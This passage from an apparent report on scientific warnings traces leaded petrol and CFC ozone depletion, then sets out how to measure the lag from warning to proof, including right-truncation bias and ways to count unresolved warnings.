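The committee had until January 1926, so its investigators could not follow anyone for long. They looked instead for people with past exposure, as Doll and Selikoff later did with asbestos workers. In October and November 1925, they examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, where motorists had used leaded petrol the longest. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the work in detail.

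One doctor took each man's work history, gave him a random number and removed any button or badge that revealed his employer. The other doctors and the laboratory staff, including Clark as one of the chemists, knew only the number. They measured the lead in the men's faeces and counted "stippled" red blood cells, whose speckled appearance can be a sign of absorbed lead. They also tested the muscles that lift the wrist, which lead poisoning weakens.

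| Group | Men | Share excreting more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers, unleaded | 21 | 6% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers, leaded | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | 83% |

The blood and faeces of the two groups of drivers were practically identical. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, and the most heavily exposed had absorbed the most. But the doctors found no recognisable lead poisoning in any of them, though they did find it in the factory workers. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

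This was careful work. The factory group was especially useful because it showed that the tests could detect ordinary lead poisoning in adults, but they could not be expected to detect a slower or subtler harm. The typical man in the leaded groups had about two years' exposure, and the committee wrote that its negative result held only for a period of that length. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 per cent of sales in either city, so the streets contained far less lead than they would later. The investigators also examined no women or children.

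The committee also had to guess how much lead the public would breathe. Kovarik reports that one member made a "very tentative" estimate from a company test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Independent measurements in the 1960s showed far more lead in city air than the member had estimated.

The committee warned in its report that longer experience might reveal lead poisoning in susceptible people, or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government never did this research, according to Rosner and Markowitz, and Ethyl paid for the later studies instead. An assessor in 1926 could fairly have written "no poisoning found in adult men after two years of light exposure" and left Henderson's warning unresolved. In practice, the finding led to leaded petrol going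 back on sale, and from 1930 to 1976 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

### "Normal" lead and natural lead

For the next forty years most research on lead came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director and the head of an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics pointed out that these men worked in a contaminated plant, so he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers were eating from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe also taught that the body could cope with lead below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults.

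His comparison groups made the harm nearly impossible to see. If everybody carries lead, the average amount looks healthy, and only people who carry far more than average seem poisoned.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the mistake while trying to work out the age of the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his chemicals and his own hair kept contaminating the samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and found how little lead uncontaminated materials contained. In 1965 he argued in a medical journal that Kehoe's "normal" levels were merely typical. His later work on ancient bodies, deep-sea fish and Greenland ice suggested that modern people carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

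Kehoe reviewed the 1965 article for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing the article so that other scientists could demolish its argument. The two men testified a week apart at Senate hearings in 1966. Kehoe said he was certain there was no danger and he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson replied that people do not suddenly go from healthy to poisoned at some threshold, and that classical lead poisoning was only the most severe end of a continuous range of effects.

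Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead a few years later, it left him off the committee, which assigned sections of the report to industry scientists. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels. That finding was hard to fault, because Patterson had measured contamination but had not yet shown the damage to the nervous system that he expected.

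### Why lost intelligence was invisible

Lead lowers a child's intelligence by an amount that no parent or doctor would notice. Intelligence tests have an average score of 100, and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. A girl who scores 103 but would have scored 108 without lead seems healthy, and nobody will ever see the higher score. The loss shows only in a comparison of average scores between groups of children who are otherwise alike.

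A small loss per child still matters a great deal across a population. If scores follow the usual bell curve and the average falls from 100 to 95.5, the share of children below 70 nearly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, and the share above 130 halves, from 2.3 to 1.1 per cent.

To detect such a difference, researchers needed a lasting record of each child's exposure. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist then working in Boston, asked young schoolchildren in two nearby towns for their shed milk teeth, and more than 2,300 of about 3,300 children provided one. In 1979 he and his colleagues published a comparison of 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth and 100 with low levels. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as parents' intelligence and education, the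 high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test.

The team also asked teachers, who did not know the lead levels, to rate the behaviour of 2,146 children. At each higher level of tooth lead, teachers more often reported problems such as being easily distracted. This steady rise is hard to explain if lead has no effect below a threshold.

In 1982, a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. The EPA examined the study and, after further analysis, accepted its findings. There was a second complaint in 1991, which Kovarik says was suggested by a law firm representing Ethyl. The inquiries found errors in the work but no misconduct.

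A single comparison of 158 children could not have proved the harm. Other groups found similar effects during the 1980s, some by following children from birth. In 1986 the EPA's scientific review accepted that low levels of lead could harm children's mental development, which makes that year a reasonable date for accepted proof. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies of 1,333 children and estimated a loss of about 7 IQ points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre, well below the threshold that Kehoe had taught.

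### Taking the lead out

American regulators began to remove lead from petrol before most of this evidence existed, partly to protect catalytic converters. Carmakers had chosen the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required much cleaner exhausts, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. In December 1973 the EPA also issued a limit on health grounds, which required refiners to reduce the average lead in a gallon of petrol to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) is an account of that limit by two of its drafters.

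Ethyl sued, and in 1974 three appeals judges threw out the rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed them in 1976, holding that the law was precautionary and did not require the agency to prove actual harm before acting. By 1986 American petrol contained at least 98 per cent less lead than in 1970.

Kovarik reports that the average blood lead of young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Lead was also being removed from paint and food cans in those years, so petrol does not account for the whole fall. But blood samples from a national health survey in the late 1970s showed the average falling closely in step with the lead in petrol. That was strong evidence against Kehoe's view that people got little of their lead from exhausts.

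The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it, 98 years after the first sales. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls adding lead to petrol "a catastrophe for global health" and compares it to the mistake made with CFCs.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley also helped introduce CFCs in the late 1920s as a safe replacement for the poisonous and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. They were safe in the home because they hardly react with anything. By the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock was finding traces of them far out over the Atlantic, and the amounts suggested that most of the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

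Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually become of them. Their answer appeared in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or break down in the lower atmosphere, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. There they meet strong ultraviolet light, which breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen:

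Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

This frees the chlorine to begin again. The cycle turns an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, which is why a trace gas could matter so much. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner layer would let more of that light reach the ground.

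The theory also gave a reason not to wait for proof. CFCs last about 50 to 100 years in the atmosphere, so ozone would stay depleted for decades after factories stopped making them.

### Aerosol bans and changing forecasts

Scientists could test parts of the theory quickly. In 1975 and 1976, balloon-borne instruments in the stratosphere showed CFCs breaking down at the expected heights and detected chlorine monoxide where the theory predicted it. The mechanism was evidently at work, but nobody could yet detect a fall in total ozone, because its natural variation was larger than the loss expected by then.

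Governments acted on this partial evidence. Spray cans then accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or to pumps. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. The European Community agreed only to a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols. Nobody restricted CFCs in refrigerators or foam production, where substitutes were harder to find, and world production soon began to grow again.

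Meanwhile the forecasts changed repeatedly. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate:

| Year of report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The basic mechanism stayed the same throughout, but chemists learned more about the many other reactions that release chlorine or lock it up in harmless compounds. In 1977, for instance, a new laboratory measurement showed that a reaction involving nitrogen oxides was much faster than they had thought, and the predicted ozone loss roughly doubled.

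An assessor who looked at the warning in 1984 might well have expected it to fail. It was still unresolved after ten years. No one had shown a global decline, and the best available estimate of the harm had fallen a long way, to a few per cent.

### The ozone hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a fall in ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Their colleagues at the Halley research station had measured ozone from the ground since 1957 by comparing wavelengths of sunlight that ozone absorbs to different degrees. The amount overhead each October was steady at around 300 Dobson units until the 1970s, but by 1984 it had fallen by more than a third, to below 200. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

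The cause of the Antarctic ozone loss was not obvious. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow, worldwide loss, mostly at high altitude, but this one was sudden, seasonal and low in the stratosphere. Some scientists thought winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below. Others suspected nitrogen compounds that formed when the sun was unusually active.

Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed in 1986 that chlorine was to blame after all, with help from the thin clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. Two stable compounds that normally keep chlorine out of action, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, can react on the surface of the cloud particles:

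HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas builds up in the dark. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks.

In August and September 1987, research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole to test the competing explanations for it. As they crossed its edge, chlorine monoxide rose to more than a hundred times its usual level. By mid-September, ozone was falling sharply just where chlorine monoxide was rising. The measurements also counted against the rival explanations, because the aircraft found neither the gases that air rising from below should have carried nor the extra nitrogen oxides that the solar theory required.

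Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before these results were public. It required industrial countries to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators relied mainly on the forecasts of worldwide ozone loss, because scientists were still arguing about the hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production in richer countries by 1996.

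### Recovery so far

In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of this year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

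The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and that its peak ozone deficit was more than 25 per cent smaller than the 1990–2010 average. Wang (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, quotes the organisation's head as saying that the ozone layer has been recovering since 2000 and should recover fully within decades.

The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade, covering 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the extra loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track. Polar temperatures vary widely from year to year, so a single season is weak evidence for or against recovery.

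### Why ozone was faster

| Harm | First warning | First systematic evidence | Accepted proof | Decisive restriction | Lag to proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public from leaded petrol | 1925 (internal letter, 1922) | 1926, no poisoning found; 1979, lower test scores | 1986 | 1986 (US); 2021 (worldwide) | 61 years |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 | 1975–1976 | 1987–1988 | Agreed 1987, complete 1996 (richer countries) | 13–14 years |

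The lag for lead depends on what counts as the same warning. Clark and Henderson predicted that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but they did not mention intelligence. A strict assessor could measure the lag from 1966, when the Surgeon General told the Senate that some studies linked lead to intellectual disability in children. The lag would then be 20 years, not much longer than for ozone. Most of the difference between the two cases comes from the four decades in which hardly anyone outside the industry studied the question.

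Molina and Rowland made a claim that other scientists could test piece by piece. They named the chemical, the reactions and the part of the atmosphere involved, so researchers knew to look for chlorine monoxide, and finding it was strong evidence for the claim. Henderson could say only that a known poison would build up and do harm. He did not know which organ would suffer first or how anyone would recognise the damage.

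Ozone researchers also had a baseline. Measurements at Halley went back to 1957, when the air contained far fewer CFCs, so the drop was easy to see. Nobody had tested the intelligence of American children both before and after leaded petrol was introduced, and Kehoe's contaminated comparison groups concealed even the rise in lead. Public agencies paid for most of the ozone research, whereas Needleman says industry funded virtually all research on lead for about fifty years.

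CFCs had few producers and ready substitutes, which made the treaty easier to agree but did little to speed up the proof. Leaded petrol had both too. Only a handful of companies ever made the additive. According to Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994), GM's own researchers had patented a blend of petrol and benzene that prevented knocking, and they knew that alcohol also worked. In public the company insisted that there was no alternative. The commercial incentives were different. Lead was Ethyl's main business, while CFCs were a small part of DuPont's, and DuPont could hope to sell whatever replaced them.

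Luck shortened the ozone lag as well. The decisive evidence came from a reaction on polar clouds that nobody had foreseen, and it happened to occur at one of the few places with a long series of measurements. Without that evidence, scientists would have had to detect a worldwide loss of a few per cent against large natural variation, which might have taken until well into the 1990s. An assessor in 1990 would then probably have had to mark the warning unresolved, even though it was true.

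## Measuring how long true warnings take to be proved

To judge newer warnings by the four histories, an assessor has to turn the histories' dates into a *lag distribution*, which gives the share of true warnings proved within any given number of years. If half of all true warnings take more than 40 years to prove, then 15 years without proof is only weak evidence against a new one. Each lag is the difference between two dates, but choosing different dates can change it tenfold. The way historians pick their cases also tends to make the typical lag look too short.

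### When to stop the clock

Deane reported on asbestos in 1898. By 1911, 13 years later, observations of workers and experiments with rats had given what the Factory Department later considered "reasonable grounds for suspicion", according to Gee and Greenberg. From Deane's report to Merewether's survey in 1930 was 32 years. It was 66 years to the general acceptance of mesothelioma in 1964, 101 to the British ban and 126 to the American rule of 2024. Writers can correctly quote any of these five figures as the time asbestos "took", but only the 32 years, or 33 counting to the regulations of 1931, measures how long it took to prove the harm that Deane described.

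The 13-year figure uses a lower standard of proof. The European Environment Agency notes that standards range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law, and considers the choice between them political because it determines who bears the consequences of a mistake. A government deciding whether to act may sensibly accept reasonable grounds, but an assessor scoring old warnings needs one standard for every case. General scientific acceptance is closest to what people mean when they say a warning came true.

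Acceptance also varies by country. The German authorities accepted that asbestos caused lung cancer six years after the 1932 warning. Doll's study came 23 years after the warning. The British government then took about another 30 years to compensate workers for the disease, and only if they also had asbestosis. Compensation rules depend on budgets and on how easily claimants can show what caused their illness, so they are a poor guide to when scientists were convinced.

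Bans are an even worse guide to when a warning was proved, because they can come long after proof or before it. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 of the 52,600 asbestos victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Scientists had already proved the harm by 1965, so that delay was political. According to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021), North America had eliminated nearly all CFC sprays by 1978. That was four years after the warning and about nine years before proof.

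An assessor who mixes dates of proof with dates of bans will get a meaningless average. The mean of 101 years for asbestos and 13 for ozone is 57, which is neither the time to proof nor the time to a ban. The mistake also affects how people judge open cases. Someone who believes that the asbestos warning took a century to be proved will think 60 years without proof is still early, although asbestosis was proved in about half that time.

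Restricting a technology can change when a warning about it is proved. Willi and colleagues calculated that the ozone hole would have been smaller if the world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975 with substitutes that already existed. The hole supplied the decisive evidence for the warning about CFCs, so a smaller one would probably have delayed the proof.

### One clock for each harm

The European Environment Agency lists asbestos as a known cause of "respiratory disease, lung and mesothelioma cancer" from 1965. Deane's 1898 warning did not mention cancer, so the 67 years between those dates are not the lag for a cancer warning. The lag for lung cancer starts in 1932 and runs 23 years to Doll's study. For mesothelioma, the agency describes the period before 1959 as one of ignorance, meaning that people did not yet know the harm was possible, so there was no warning to score.

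Splitting harms too finely also distorts the measured lag. For leaded petrol, timing lost intelligence separately cuts the lag from 61 years to 20. A reasonable precaution is to write down the harm in the warner's own terms before looking up what happened, since it is tempting afterwards to widen the wording to cover whatever scientists later found.

### When to start the clock

The delay could be measured from the first warning, the first mass exposure, or the first time somebody could have measured the harm. The table compares the first two starting points for the harms in the four histories. The exposure dates are rough: the opening of the Canadian asbestos mines, the period by which Americans were smoking heavily, and the years when leaded petrol and CFCs went on sale.

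| Harm | Mass exposure | First warning | Accepted proof | Years from exposure to proof | Years from warning to proof | Years from warning to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 1879 | 1898 | 1931 | 52 | 33 | 101 (UK) |
| Lung cancer from asbestos | 1879 | 1932 | 1955–1960 | 76–81 | 23–28 | 67 (UK) |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | 1879 | 1960 | 1964 | 85 | 4 | 39 (UK) |
| Lung cancer from cigarettes | about 1920 | 1929 | 1957–1964 | 37–44 | 28–35 | still on sale |
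| Harm to the public from leaded petrol | 1923 | 1925 | 1986 | 63 | 61 | 61 (US), 96 (worldwide) |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | 1987–1988 | 57–58 | 13–14 | 22 (richer countries) |

Mesothelioma has the shortest lag counted from the warning and the longest counted from the start of exposure, because the warning came 81 years after mining began. In general, the longer people had been exposed before the warning, the sooner proof followed. Leaded petrol had been on sale for two years when Henderson warned about it, and proof took another 61 years. For cigarettes and asbestosis, with 9 and 19 years of exposure before the warning, proof took around 30 years. For CFCs and asbestos lung cancer, with 44 and 53 years of earlier exposure, it took between 13 and 28 years.

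Six harms from four technologies are too few to establish a rule, and some of the pattern is arithmetic, because a later warning leaves less time before any given date of proof. But there is also a good reason to expect later warnings to be proved sooner, since they can be based on harm that has already happened. The four years for mesothelioma are therefore no guide to how long a warning about a new product would take to be proved.

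Starting the clock instead when the harm first became measurable shows how much of the delay people could have avoided. If a survey could have exposed asbestosis by 1906, as Gee and Greenberg think, the avoidable delay was at least 24 years. For ozone, according to Willi and colleagues, scientists in 1974 expected noticeable depletion only in the middle of the twenty-first century. By that estimate, the clock would not have started for another 75 years or so.

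That expectation was wrong, which is the practical objection to this starting point. The date is known only after somebody has found the harm, so an assessor cannot use it for a warning that is still open. Exposure dates are available for open warnings, but measuring from them includes time before anyone had made a claim. For scoring, it is best to measure from the first warning, provided the assessor also records how long exposure had already lasted.

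### Calendar years and exposure

Harm usually depends on how much exposure people have had, although calendar years are easy to count. Merewether found no asbestosis among workers with less than four years' service, so even a very dusty factory that hired only new workers would have had no cases for several years.

Adding up everybody's exposure does not solve the problem, because the total hides how long ago each person started. A thousand workers who started ten years ago and 250 who started forty years ago both add up to 10,000 worker-years. But the accumulated risk of mesothelioma grows as about the fourth power of the time since first exposure, so each worker who started forty years ago has faced about 4⁴ = 256 times the risk of one who started ten years ago. Assuming the same dust levels and ignoring deaths from other causes, the smaller group will have had about 64 times as many cases.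 A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 10,000 worker-years without a cancer even if nearly all of those years came from recent recruits.

The right measure also depends on the disease. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestosis and lung cancer usually seemed to need ten or more years of exposure, but that a few months could be enough for mesothelioma. Alice Jefferson, the subject of a 1982 television documentary, developed it at 47 after working for a few months at a Yorkshire asbestos factory. Judged by years of service, she would have seemed among the safest employees, and only the time since her first exposure would have shown the danger.

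If exposure to a new technology grows quickly, people may have more exposure to it in ten years than they had to an older one in the previous fifty, but if it grows slowly they may have hardly any. An assessor can allow for this by recording both calendar years and total exposure, though the choice of exposure unit needs more justification for something other than dust or fumes.

### The parts of a lag

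The lag to proof has four parts. *Build-up* is the time until enough people, or enough of the environment, have been exposed for the harm to show. Latency comes next, followed by *detection*, the time from when the harm could first be found until a study finds it. *Acceptance* is the time from that study until scientists generally agree. The parts overlap, since some people fall ill while others are first being exposed, but even a rough division helps explain why total lags differ so much.

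| Harm | Build-up and latency left after the warning | Detection | Acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 0–8 years | 24–32 years | 1 year | 33 years |
| Lung cancer from asbestos | 23 years together with detection | included at left | 0–5 years | 23–28 years |
| Mesothelioma from asbestos | none | under a year | 4 years | 4 years |
| Lung cancer from cigarettes | little or none | 10 years | 18–25 years | 28–35 years |
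| Harm to the public from leaded petrol | about 12 years | about 42 years | 7 years | 61 years |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 11 years together with detection | included at left | 2–3 years | 13–14 years |

Some of these divisions are guesses. The 12 years for leaded petrol are based on the assumption that the harm became detectable in about 1937, when children born after the fuel took over the American market in 1930 had reached school age. Detection then took until Needleman's study in 1979. For cigarettes, Müller's 1939 comparison is counted as the detection. If Doll and Hill's 1950 study were counted instead, detection would take 21 years and acceptance 7 to 14.

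Latency is the part least likely to carry over to another technology. The forty years for mesothelioma depends on how asbestos fibres affect human tissue, so it gives no reason to expect forty years from a chemical, a machine or a computer program. Build-up depends on how fast people adopt the product. British asbestos imports peaked 50 to 60 years before the expected peak in mesothelioma deaths, whereas leaded petrol went from a few per cent of sales in its earliest markets to about 90 per cent nationally within five years.

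Detection and acceptance depend more on people and institutions, so they are better candidates for carrying over to other technologies. An assessor can ask about any technology whether somebody keeps records, whether an unexposed group exists for comparison, and who pays for the research. The numbers don't carry over, though. Forty-two years for lead reflects a period when industry paid for nearly all the research. Once a good study existed, acceptance took seven years or less for every harm except lung cancer from cigarettes. That may not hold for a harm that no established science is equipped to judge, because researchers could settle all six of these cases by counting cases of illness or measuring chemicals.

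### The warnings missing from the list

The choice of cases can cause a larger error than mismeasuring individual lags. Suppose that true warnings take 10, 30, 50 or 70 years to prove, equally often, so the mean is 40. In 2001, someone lists the warnings from 1960 that have been proved. The list includes those proved in 1970 and 1990 but omits those that will be proved in 2010 and 2030. Its mean lag is 20 years, half the true figure, although every date on it is correct.

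Statisticians call this *right truncation*, meaning that the list omits every case whose outcome came after it was made. The light bulb data were right-censored instead, because the engineer could count the bulbs still burning. If she had collected burnt-out bulbs from a bin, she would not have known how many others there were. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, describe how such data arise when a case is noticed at the second of two events and somebody then looks up the date of the first. A historian who begins with a proved hazard and searches the archives for the earliest warning collects data in the same way.

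The list becomes more misleading when it covers several periods. Suppose there are equal numbers of true warnings from each of five years, with the same four lags. A warning's *follow-up* is the time from its start date to the day the list closes.

| Warnings issued | Follow-up by 2001 | Lags that appear on the list | Mean lag on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 101 years | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 years |
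| 1920 | 81 years | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 years |
| 1940 | 61 years | 10, 30, 50 | 30 years |
| 1960 | 41 years | 10, 30 | 20 years |
| 1980 | 21 years | 10 | 10 years |

A reader would conclude that science had become four times faster at proving harms, when its speed had not changed. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes the same illusion in records of people who have died of an infection. Those who fell ill most recently seem to have died fastest, because the slower deaths have not happened yet.

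The list can be corrected if it includes some old enough warnings. The method works backwards from the longest lag. Only the warnings of 1900 and 1920 had time to show a lag of 70 years, and a quarter of those on the list have one, so a quarter of all true warnings take 70 years. For 50 years, the 1940 warnings can be added. Among cases from those three years that were proved within 50 years, a third took the full 50, and a third of the remaining three-quarters is another quarter. The same step for 30 years gives a quarter again, and the last quarter took 10. In general, the share proved within *t* years is the product, over every lag *j* longer than *t*, of

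1 − *d*ⱼ/*m*ⱼ,

where *d*ⱼ is the number of cases on the list with a lag of *j* years, and *m*ⱼ is the number with a lag of *j* or less whose follow-up was at least *j*.

This works only up to the longest follow-up on the list. If all the warnings date from 1960, the calculation can show how lags under 41 years are distributed, but not what share of true warnings took longer, which could be anywhere from none to nearly all. Seaman and colleagues stress that fitting a smooth curve to the data does not remove the problem. Several curves may fit equally well within the observed range but differ completely beyond it.

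### AIDS patients infected by transfusion

The best-known real example comes from the early AIDS epidemic. Doctors needed to know the incubation period, the time from HIV infection to AIDS diagnosis, to estimate how many people were infected for each reported case. Most patients could not say when they had been infected, but medical records gave the date for people infected by a blood transfusion.

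The US Centers for Disease Control collected such cases. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression*, a recent reanalysis, describes 295 of them: 34 children aged four or under, 120 people aged 5 to 59, and 141 older patients. All were diagnosed between 1982 and 1986. Someone infected in 1984 could therefore be included only if AIDS developed within about two years, and the data excluded anyone who was infected but still well.

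To correct for this, statisticians had to estimate how many people had been infected in each year, including those not yet ill. They commonly assumed that infections had grown exponentially, so that the few patients with early infections and long incubation periods represented a larger number of people infected more recently. They also had to assume a shape for the distribution of incubation periods. Because they had so little information about long incubation periods, their results varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987) report in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* that one statistical analysis had suggested a mean of 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher calculation had suggested 15. Their own analysis gave a mean of 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, 5.50 years for older patients and 1.97 for young children.

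Later research could follow people forward from infection. In pooled data on 13,030 people from 15 countries, before effective treatment became widespread in 1996, half of those infected at ages 15 to 24 developed AIDS within 11.0 years, and half of those infected at 45 to 54 did so within 7.7 years. Medley and colleagues had estimated a median of 7.97 years for their broad adult group, which was close for middle-aged people but too short for young adults. Their estimate was still far more accurate than 4.5 years, and they had made it years before most of the slow cases could have appeared.

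COVID-19 provided a quicker test because its incubation period lasts only days. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the mean from 65 Wuhan cases, in data that ended on 20 January 2020 while infections were growing fast. The estimate was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. A larger set of Wuhan cases, running to 9 February, gave a corrected mean of 4.84 days, so the earlier correction had removed most of the error. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected figures, so that readers can see how much the correction matters. The same advice would suit anyone who publishes lags for warnings.

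### Casebooks of proved warnings

The European Environment Agency's two casebooks are an obvious source of more lags. For the 2001 volume, the agency asked experts on well-known hazards to date the early warnings. These hazards were well known because somebody had already proved them, so a true warning from 1960 that was still unproved in 2001 was unlikely to be included. Hansen and Tickner recall that the editors also invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but that no suitable ones emerged.

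The 2013 volume has the same difficulty in nine chapters, on hazards such as leaded petrol, beryllium and vinyl chloride. Other chapters cover newer subjects, including mobile phones and nanotechnology, whose outcomes the European Environment Agency did not claim to know. An assessor could treat these as right-censored, with a start date and a minimum lag. But the agency chose them because people were worried about them in 2013, so they don't represent all the warnings open at the time.

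The six harms in the lag table show the pattern that truncation would produce. Using the midpoint of each range, the four warnings issued between 1898 and 1932 took about 38 years on average to be proved, and the two from 1960 and 1974 took about nine. Some of the difference is probably real, since epidemiology improved greatly and both later warnings concerned products in use for decades. Six cases are too few to separate these effects from truncation. If the list had closed in 2001, the correction described above would raise the mean lag modestly, from 28 years to about 33, but would still leave out any warning whose lag exceeds the available follow-up.

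The casebooks are about late action on early warnings, so they are likely to leave out warnings that scientists confirmed within two years and governments promptly heeded. Omitting these cases makes the typical lag look longer. Authors who already know that a hazard was real may also search harder for an early hint, which moves the start date back and lengthens the measured lag. These biases could offset or even outweigh the effect of truncation, but nobody can tell from the casebooks alone whether they do.

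The remedy is to collect warnings by the date they were made, regardless of outcome, and then follow all of them forward. Mazur's list of controversies comes closer to this than the casebooks do, because its source predates many of the outcomes. Such a list will include refuted warnings and many unresolved ones, and an assessor must decide how to count them.

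## Simple ways to count unresolved warnings

An assessor who has collected warnings by date can handle the unresolved ones in four ways that need only arithmetic. The assessor can leave them out, count them as false, or include only warnings older than a fixed number of years. The assessor can also report a range for the share of warnings that came true, treating every unresolved warning as false for the low end and as true for the high end.

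The 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner collected make a good test, because so many of them are still open. The two researchers sorted them into six groups:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Acrylamide in food |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
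| Risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The label "too narrow a definition of risk" applied to cases where the critic had looked at only one of several possible harms. The "trade-off" label applied where removing one risk would create another. Nitrites in bacon, for instance, can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism. "Unregulated alarm" meant only that no government had acted. None of these labels shows whether the warning was true, and excluding the 24 cases that carry them leaves 64.

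| Treatment of the 32 open cases | Calculation | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| Counted as false | 28 of 64 | 44% |
| Counted as true | 60 of 64 | 94% |

### Leaving them out

An assessor who leaves out the unresolved warnings relies only on verdicts that scientists have reached and does not have to guess at the rest. This gives the correct share of true warnings if scientists settle true and false warnings at the same rate. Suppose that 56 of the 64 warnings are true and eight are false. Scientists have then settled half of each kind, 28 of the 56 and four of the eight, and the share of true warnings is 88 per cent both among the settled warnings and among all 64.

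Suppose instead that only 32 are true. Scientists have proved 28 of the 32 true warnings and refuted only four of the 32 false ones. The counts are the same, so the assessor again arrives at 88 per cent, although the right answer is now 50. The assessor cannot tell from the counts alone which case is closer to the truth.

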